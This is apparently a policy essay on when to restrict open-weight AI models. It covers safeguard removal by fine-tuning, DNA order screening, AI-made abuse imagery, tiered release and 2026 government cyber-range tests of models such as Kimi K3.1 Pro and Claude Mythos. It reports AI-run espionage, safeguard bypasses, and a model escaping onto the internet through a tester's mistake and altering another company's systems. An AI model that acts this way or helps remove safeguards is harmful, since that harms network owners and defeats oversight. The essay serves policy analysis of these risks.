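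Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, left the sensitive material in the training data but directed what the model learned from it into separate modules. A developer could keep a virology module for trusted laboratories and publish the model without it. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module held up against fine-tuning about as well as filtering the training data did. However, the attacker in these tests had only about half a million tokens to work with.

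The least encouraging result comes from Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text and are usually published with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse with viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it might eventually become a serious obstacle.

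The missing sequences were mostly in public databases, so an attacker wouldn't face the difficulty that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to either the models or the data may be necessary. Their result makes data controls look more useful, because the models didn't readily learn about a missing family of viruses from the remaining families.

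Nobody has found a permanent safeguard, but researchers can measure how hard one is to remove. That measurement is more useful to a legislator than a claim that a model is or isn't "tamper-resistant". A duty to test could require the developer of an open-weight model to report roughly how much text, money and skill an outside team needed to restore a dangerous ability. If the team needed only $80 and a public database, the safeguard should carry almost no weight in the decision to publish the model.

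### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who restores a model's knowledge of viruses still has to make a virus. Many ways of making one involve ordering DNA from a manufacturer, which can refuse the order no matter which model the customer used.

Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. A specialist reviews any match and may ask what the order is for. Screening is good at catching sequences that closely resemble known dangers, but weaker at catching those that look different and would have a similar effect. AI tools for designing proteins can produce such sequences.

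Microsoft researchers, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, led a study of this weakness that *Science* published in October 2025. The team used openly available design tools to produce, on a computer, more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran these through four screening programs, which failed to detect many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix, after which the programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

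Some versions still got through, and it is uncertain how many would have worked because nobody made the proteins. But the study is good evidence for people who prefer to strengthen defences. Nobody could have recalled the design tools, yet a fairly small group of companies and researchers closed most of the gap without restricting them, partly because the people who found the gap wanted to close it.

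Screening can catch a dangerous DNA order only if the supplier does it. Members of the main industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promise to screen, and the consortium has said they hold about 80 percent of the world market. The promise doesn't bind other companies. A US framework from 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy from suppliers that screen, but it left private buyers free to go elsewhere, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it. Screening also has no effect on a pathogen that somebody already has.

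These gaps don't prove the harm is beyond control. Legislators could require every supplier to screen, and could put a similar duty on the machines' makers. A government that has left screening voluntary can't easily say it has tried everything short of restricting models. It could fairly argue that a dangerous model will arrive before a screening law takes effect, but it would then need evidence about the timing as well as the model.

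### Abuse images made with open models

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery has already caused harm, and every kind of containment has failed to some degree. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It put about two-thirds of them in the most serious category under British law. The real number is presumably higher, since these are only the videos its analysts found. Some of this material shows real children, including victims of earlier abuse.

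Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues. Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open image models, in August 2022. The company later filtered sexual images out of the training data for its next major version, and in 2024 a widely used older version disappeared from its main page on Hugging Face. By then, people had copies of the older models on their own computers. Filters that check finished images didn't help much either, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

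A rule aimed at the largest models would have missed the ones used to make this imagery. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that people make it with models well below 10 billion parameters, which was the minimum size in the US government's definition of a dual-use model. Many of these models run on an ordinary home computer, so cloud companies can't block them.

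Efforts to stop the images from spreading have also been only partly successful. Online platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image isn't on the list until somebody finds it. Removing it afterwards doesn't undo the harm to a child whose likeness has already spread. The number of images grew even though rules on use were already in place. In Britain, making or possessing realistic images of this kind was a crime long before these models existed.

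This comes close to meeting Casado's threshold. The harm is real, and nobody has contained the models. Its novelty is more debatable, since people made fake abuse images with older software, but Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models had added considerably to the wider problem of sexual images made without consent. Those who would act before harm is shown can fairly say that the proof came too late for a release rule to work.

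It is less clear what that rule should have been. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. A duty to check the training data would have imposed little burden and been plainly justified, but nobody knows how much later abuse it would have prevented.

In Britain, the law on use made it difficult to test the models before release and so to gather the evidence needed for a rule on release. A developer who checked whether a model could produce abuse images risked committing a crime by producing one. In November 2025 the government proposed a change to the law that would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-safety organisations, carry out such checks.

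### The British offence and its single unlawful purpose

The British government also decided to make the tools themselves illegal. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would outlaw making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and it was still before the House of Lords at the end of that year.

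The British clause goes further than a use rule because somebody could break it before generating any images. It also goes further than American malware law, which, as Ramaswamy describes it, generally punishes people for transmitting malicious code but not for writing it. The clause covers both the person who adapts a model and the person who passes it on. Making a tool is different from using it, though Casado treated even a chatbot built for criminals as a case of use.

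Such a rule is much easier to justify than a limit on general models, mainly because it deprives nobody of anything lawful. A general image model has millions of honest users, so a government that restricts it has to estimate how many people will misuse it and decide whether preventing that is worth the burden on everyone else. Restricting a tool that somebody has adapted to make abuse images doesn't require that judgment, because the tool has no honest users. The government also doesn't have to predict what future models will do or choose an amount of computing power above which the law applies.

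The rule can also help without stopping every copy. It gives the police grounds to act if they find the tool on a suspect's computer but no images. An imperfectly enforced ban on an abuse tool only lets some criminals escape, whereas one on a general model might take it away from honest users while criminals kept their copies.

For the same reason, the clause can't solve the whole problem. It would punish people who adapt general models for abuse, but it would leave those models available for others to adapt. A similar clause would also work poorly for biology or hacking, where few useful tools have only an unlawful purpose. A model's information about how a virus spreads can help somebody design a vaccine, and a program that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has to repair them.

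### Releasing general models in tiers

Several proposals for general models offer options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would allow more openness as a developer demonstrates more safety. Developers would publish weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". This reverses Casado's burden of proof. But as Krueger's remark about testing suggests, nobody may be able to prove that a very capable model is safe.

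Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme with three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers or an online service |
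| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable danger, taken from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

To place a model, the developer considers what it could do if a well-resourced team altered it, who might misuse it and in what setting. It then compares that danger with "societal resilience", or how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable later, once DNA companies have better screening. This sensibly combines evidence about safeguards with evidence about other defences. But published weights are available in every country at once, and a developer that considers only the best-prepared countries will underestimate the danger to the rest.

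The yellow-zone options also vary a good deal in how much control they preserve. The developer can withdraw a model that stays on its own servers, but if approved users can download it, one of them can leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A government could require staged release, one of the options on NTIA's list, but the stages are useful only if someone is prepared to halt the release before the last stage.

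Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which part of the model runs on the user's computer and part stays on the developer's server. The user gets some of the benefits of a local model, and the developer can still cut off access. But this setup is slow because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and attackers can often reconstruct the developer's part when it is small. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model the developer would have to keep on its server.

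All of these schemes are weaker if each developer chooses its own standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that while Anthropic was adding protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure didn't test for help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no one was required to check before people could download it.

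## Hacking ability in 2026: the threshold applied to a real case

Tests of biological ability stop well short of a real attack, but researchers can test hacking by letting a model attack a whole computer network built for the purpose. Criminals also attack real networks every day, so evidence of harm can appear before a catastrophe does. During 2026 a powerful hacking ability spread from closed models to an open-weight one, which makes hacking the best case for testing Casado's conditions.

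### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to a small number of partners and launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes two ways it tested the model. The first used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

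Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. AISI therefore also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks with flaws arranged so that an attacker can get from a first foothold to full control. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. A model starts inside the network with a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI records how far it gets in each of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

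OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up. In early May, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had finished the same range in two attempts out of ten and beaten Mythos Preview on some of the puzzles. About a week later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six attempts out of ten. It also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

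No cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, as some sceptics pointed out. That is a fair reason to discount the more dramatic warnings, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download such a model, because GPT-5.5 is closed and has safeguards that OpenAI can update.

These early ranges were also easy targets, with no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. AISI planned harder ranges, partly because the existing ones would soon stop showing which of the best models was more capable.

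### What the June order was based on

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led the company to switch both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it reviewed a demonstration. Anthropic says the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that it found other public models could discover them without a bypass.

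If that account is right, the order met none of Casado's conditions. The risk wasn't new, and Anthropic could contain it by withdrawing the models, which it did at once. But this is only one side's account, and the government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes.

In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his letter, which cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's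 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

For 19 days the US government severely restricted two models without telling the public which finding had prompted the restriction or which had ended it. Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. A trigger fixed in advance would at least have given the government and Anthropic a standard to argue about.

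### How far open-weight models trailed in July

In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how long a leading hacking ability stays confined to closed models. AISI finds the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model on the same tests, then counts the months between their releases.

The open-weight model best at hacking at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap, or runway, at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had been 6 to 10 months.

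AISI trusted the short tasks more than the ranges because it had only a few ranges. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. A larger uncertainty was whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump as quickly. The July figure could not show this because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before that jump.

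Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave a partial answer the same month. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published joint test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of writing exploits for recent flaws in web browser software, the best models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none.

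But K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April. The runway was therefore a little over three months if measured by first success, and longer if measured by typical performance.

The Decoder suggested that K3 is weak at writing exploits because Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers. Few of those answers would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such answers. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that safeguards on a closed model can also slow down its imitators, though they did not slow Moonshot for long.

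### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the December tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights in November, after trying to limit the model's hacking ability. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) examines the company's explanation closely. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, and traced this to security material in its general data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

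The company then compared versions on its own test, in which a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released version still solved more than twice the share of tasks that Kimi K3 had.

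Moonshot defends the release on the principle that open weights shouldn't extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier credits the company with publishing a rare comparison but points out that nobody outside the company could check it. The principle also sets no upper limit on how dangerous an open-weight model may be, provided a closed model reached that level first.

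AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports on three new ranges that answer some of the objections to the old ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes how they differ.

| Range | What the model faces | Full attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Full attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine and other baseline protections. The model starts inside. | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
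| Doing Life Advanced | A harder version with up-to-date software. The model starts outside, without a password. | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route, in which security reviewers knew of no way to break in. | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing.

The first two ranges show that antivirus software and baseline settings don't reliably stop either model. This is much more worrying than the April result, which came from networks with no defensive software. But the new ranges still had no defenders who respond to an attack and no penalty for raising an alarm. They also lacked the cloud services that many companies use, and AISI did not test exploit writing separately.

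With so few attempts, "comparable" means that AISI found no clear difference between the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. No successes in twelve are compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four, so these models may sometimes succeed against Zero Energy even though the table shows no successes.

The runway had stayed roughly the same length. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out slightly later. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so something close to this ability had existed in a closed model since April. A government that had started preparing then would have had about seven months.

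### Whether anyone has shown the risk

AISI has shown an ability. Showing a risk also requires evidence that people would use that ability and that it would work on real victims. The step from ability to risk is much smaller in hacking than in biology, because few people try to make biological weapons, while many people attack networks for a living and many of the targets are poorly defended.

Documented attacks by AI predate Mythos. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude's programming tool to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the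 main steps. Claude's output exaggerated some findings and included invented ones, so the operators had to check it.

Some critics were sceptical of this account (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). For a while, evidence from elsewhere was limited. In February 2026 the chief scientist of NCC Group, a security company that responds to many incidents, saw "little evidence" of AI coordinating and carrying out attacks, although he expected it to happen (NCC Group, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

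More reports had appeared by November. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists one from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and another in which the security company CrowdStrike says that a group linked to China used AI agents to target more than 200 organisations. Models have also broken into outside companies during tests, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and MacCarthy describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems.

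Some AI-run attacks succeed, which meets the first condition on any reasonable reading, including Ramaswamy's stricter one. But nobody has shown that these attacks have caused a catastrophe, or measured how much more damage the attackers have done with AI than they would have done without it.

The evidence is weakest for open-weight models, partly because their developers can't monitor how they are used. Moonshot can't watch people run Kimi on their own machines, whereas Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because it could see what its customers were doing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's later study of a year of such cases. Mishcon de Reya cautions that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring, in which case the published cases understate what they do. The demand for proof is therefore hardest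 to satisfy for the models that nobody can withdraw, and a lack of reported attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro would mean little, particularly so soon after its release.

### Whether the risk is new

Attackers mostly use AI for things they already did. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's work for more than 625,000 organisations, finds that AI lets attackers and defenders move faster "through familiar operations". It describes the evidence of entirely novel attacks as "limited rather than absent". The group that used Claude in 2025 also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available security tools.

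If the risk has to be of a new class, as in Casado's 2024 essay, hacking by AI probably fails the second condition. It is still theft, spying and sabotage, which existing criminal law covers.

But on the podcast, Casado asked for a risk that today's computers don't pose, and gave the internet worm as a past example. By this standard the risk from AI hacking is new, even though the individual steps of an attack are not. A worm repeats what its author wrote, while a model can look at an unfamiliar network, form a plan and try something else when a step fails. Before April 2026, no model AISI had tested could complete a 32-step attack. Work that had needed an expert's time now needs only computing power, which an attacker can buy in any quantity.

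It is much less clear that Kimi K3.1 Pro by itself added anything new. Moonshot itself reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test of exploiting flaws, compared with Kimi's 81 percent. A government that compared Kimi only with other open-weight models could therefore have approved it.

### Whether running costs contain it

In April Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects piece on Mythos, argued that cost would limit the damage from an open-weight equivalent. He guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 Nvidia H100 processors, at around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford this than could download the weights. He wrote that the model would give the best attackers better tools, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager". He stressed that his figures were rough.

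The model that arrived, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was smaller. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. If costs rise in proportion to size, then by Lambert's figures it would need about 35 processors and cost about $3,500 a day. Most teenagers couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang expecting a ransom could.

Most users don't need to rent a whole set of processors, because they can pay a company that shares its hardware among many customers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. AISI found that each successful attack cost about $42 at such prices, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

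That figure covers only the attempts that worked. On the Doing Life range, Kimi failed seven times out of ten, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $140 once the failures are included. Failures may cost more, because a model that never finishes can use up its whole budget of 200 million tokens. If every failure had done so at the basic input price, each success would have cost roughly $1,000. On the advanced range, where Kimi succeeded once, the same assumptions put the cost of that success between $420 and about $3,600. All of these sums are small compared with what an attacker can earn from attacking a company.

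Lambert was right that running a very large model is expensive, but the expense doesn't limit the ability to the best attackers, who aren't the only ones able to pay for a service that runs it. Using a service restores some control, since the provider can watch for misuse and ban customers. But any company with enough hardware can offer Kimi, so that control is only as strong as the least careful provider's. An attacker who wants no supervision at all can rent the processors at a higher price.

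His other points have held up better. He objected to the security of essential infrastructure depending on one private company, and two months later a government order cut off everyone who used that company's best models, including defenders. He also said he would change his mind if open-weight models kept up with closed ones and Mythos proved weak as a defensive tool. In that case, he thought governments should look for ways to monitor and perhaps regulate specific abilities of open-weight models. The first half of that condition now looks satisfied, because the gap AISI measured is shorter than the "6-18 month delay" he had called a blessing.

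### Whether patching contains it

The second half of Lambert's condition depends on what defenders have done with the time, and some have used it well. Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

Britain's NCSC warns that finding flaws helps only organisations with the staff and procedures to act on them, as Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports. Unlike a browser company, a small clinic with one part-time technician lacks them.

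AISI's ranges roughly show where good defences still work. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through Zero Energy, the network with no known weaknesses. This supports the advice in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, that effective security controls remain the best protection. But Doing Life also followed official guidance, at the baseline level, and both models sometimes took it over completely, so organisations can no longer count on minimum controls alone.

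This protection may also be temporary. Faisal reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, and AISI cites the NCSC's forecast that open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the forecast is right, defenders have some months to prepare for a freely available model that can break into a network in which reviewers found nothing to fix. Constant monitoring and quick response might still stop such a model, but these ranges did not test those defenses.

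For now, nobody can contain open-weight models once they are released, but defenders can prevent some of the harm. Large, careful organisations have a good chance of stopping an attack by today's models. Many small ones don't, and developers can't help them by withdrawing the models.

### What each position would conclude

Casado could still say that the threshold has not been crossed, because the crimes are familiar, well-defended networks hold out against the best open-weight model that AISI has tested, and defenders have the same tools. But he offered only a conversation about regulating development, and the evidence is surely good enough for that. Real attacks have happened, a downloadable model can do something that no computer system could do a year ago, and the developer can't take it back. Short of a disaster, it is hard to say what more evidence a supporter of the threshold could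 want before having that conversation.

People who favor acting before harm is shown can argue that the government test results came too late or could not be acted on. AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out, too late for any rule on release to use them. The joint British and American results on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but neither government had a way to act on them. Opponents can answer that the weights of both models are now public and no catastrophe has followed. That offers some reassurance about K3, which has been out since the summer, but very little about K3.1 Pro, which is newer.

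The ranges could serve as triggers with little change, but the choice of range makes a large difference. A trigger set at a single success on The Last Ones would have stopped Kimi K3 in July because of one attack on a network without defences. A trigger based on Doing Life would have stopped K3.1 Pro, and one based on Zero Energy would have stopped neither model. Zero Energy seems the best of the three for a rule as severe as a ban on publishing weights, because ordinary precautions can deal with much of what the easier ranges measure. The GPT-6 Astra models already reach that trigger. If open-weight models go on trailing by 4 to 7 months, one of them could match the Astra models in the first half of 2027, so a government that wants this trigger would need the law in place by then.

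Moonshot is in Beijing, however, so no American rule on publishing weights would have bound it. This is the best argument for putting defence first, since a clinic with better security is safer from Kimi whatever either government decides. But supporters of that approach need to offer more than the standard advice, because a network that followed the baseline guidance was still compromised. Somebody will have to pay for monitoring and repairs at organisations that can't afford them.

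### What the American testing framework covers

A trigger of this kind depends on official testing, and in the United States it is hard to find out what the government tests. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

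Few details of the framework have emerged, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He argues that they were fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models over alleged copying and went too far, because opposing a ban is no reason to exempt a model from testing. He gives the example of Meta, which kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The framework would apparently cover a model like 1.1 but not one like 1.2, although only the closed model can be withdrawn.

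One objection to testing open-weight models is that users can remove whatever safeguards the testers approve. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, which is true but doesn't really answer the objection. A better reply is that officials can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though they would not have needed to remove any from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

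The exclusion is not complete in practice, because CAISI helped test Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release. The American government can evidently examine a Chinese open-weight model in about a week when it chooses to. But it has not publicly committed to doing so every time, or said how it would respond to a bad result.

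## When waiting costs more than acting

People usually need less evidence of danger before they act when the possible harm is worse. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a mushroom is edible still throws it away, because eating a poisonous one can kill and wasting a good one hardly matters. Casado's threshold, by contrast, requires proof however large the possible harm, and whether the proposed rule is a short delay or a permanent ban. A simple calculation shows when that policy makes sense.

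### A model of the choice

Suppose tests of a closed model suggest, without proving, that an open-weight model with the same ability would be dangerous. A government can forbid developers to publish such weights now, or it can wait for proof. On average, acting now does more good than harm if

p × r × u × e × H > C + (1 − p) × s × K

The left side is the harm the government can expect to prevent by acting before it has proof, and the right side is the rule's expected cost.

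| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the capability is dangerous | 2% |
| r | Chance that somebody publishes the weights before proof arrives | 0.5 |
| u | Share of the harm that nobody could avert afterwards | 0.4 |
| e | Share of that remaining harm that the rule would prevent | 1 |
| H | Harm if a dangerous capability spreads | $500 billion |
| C | Cost of the restriction while everyone waits for evidence | $1 billion |
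| s | Chance that a needless rule stays in force | 0.3 |
| K | Cost if it does | $20 billion |

With these values, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × $500 billion, or $2 billion. The right side is $1 billion + 0.98 × 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6.88 billion. The government should wait, even though the harm it fears is 25 times the cost of a needless rule that persists.

If the harm would be $2 trillion, the left side rises to $8 billion and the government should act, even though its evidence is no better. If the rule would prevent only half of that harm, perhaps because foreign developers would publish anyway, the left side falls to $4 billion and the government should wait.

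The figures are invented, and the model is only an illustration. It treats a capability as either dangerous or harmless and gives no extra weight to disasters from which a society might not recover. It also assumes that the government would act promptly once it had proof, and it leaves out anything people might learn by using the AI.

### What a fixed demand for proof assumes

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest value of p at which the government should act:

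p = (C + s × K) / (r × u × e × H + s × K)

In the first example, the threshold is 6.6 percent. It falls to 1.7 percent if the harm is $2,000 billion, or to 3.4 percent if the rule is also only half effective. The government would be right to wait until it was 90 percent sure only if the harm were about $9 billion. Requiring something close to proof therefore suits modest harms much better than catastrophes.

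The burden of the rule matters as much as the harm. Suppose a duty to test models costs $0.1 billion at first and $1 billion if it persists needlessly, and prevents only a quarter of the harm that a ban would. With the other values from the first example, it prevents $0.5 billion of expected harm at an expected cost of about $0.39 billion. A testing duty is therefore justified at the same 2 percent chance that was too low to justify a ban.

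Casado's conditions correspond roughly to a high p, a harm that existing computers don't already cause, and a high u. He requires all of them, but in the model a large enough harm can make up for weak evidence. His threshold therefore doesn't follow from the model and needs another defence. Two good candidates are that officials may be unable to estimate p and that a needless rule may be too hard to remove.

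Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates should not be trusted. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median participant with a good forecasting record put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

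Past accuracy doesn't settle which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. With a standard scoring method, detecting this error would take about a hundred million forecasts.

A disagreement as wide as the one in the tournament would reverse the model's result. With $2,000 billion at stake, the government should act if p is 3 percent and wait if it is 0.38 percent. But extinction is about the hardest risk to estimate, and AISI's simulated attacks provide a much better basis for estimating the risk from hacking. Distrust of forecasts is a good reason to ignore numbers based on intuition, but not to ignore test results.

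One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable principle of fairness, but it doesn't address whether waiting would do more harm than acting. Fairness also matters for the victims of a dangerous release, who wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

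Some evidence supports the fear that rules will persist. Of the US state policies that voters narrowly approved in referendums, just under 80 percent were in force a century later, compared with just under 40 percent of those that voters narrowly rejected. The gap seems to last mainly because people stop paying attention. But a decision not to regulate can last for the same reason, so a legislature that waits may miss its chance to regulate.

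Some rules are also much easier to remove than others, so the fear of permanent rules is mostly a reason to make them temporary. The NIH relaxed its limits on recombinant DNA within a few years, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 19 days. A legislature can write an end date into a law, though a later legislature may renew the law out of habit. If an end date cut s from 0.3 to 0.05 in the first example, the expected cost would fall from $6.88 billion to $1.98 billion, just below the $2 billion of harm prevented.

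### What economists say about choices that can't be undone

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, gives economists' usual conclusion that a positive expected return is generally not enough to justify an irreversible investment when the payoff is uncertain. A company that waits may learn that the investment is a bad one. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Laws are different because legislatures sometimes repeal them, though a defender of the threshold could argue that passing one is the same kind of commitment.

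Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy, whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's power. People learn about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

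An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the industry is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would lose if it were stuck. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting where the damage would be smallest.

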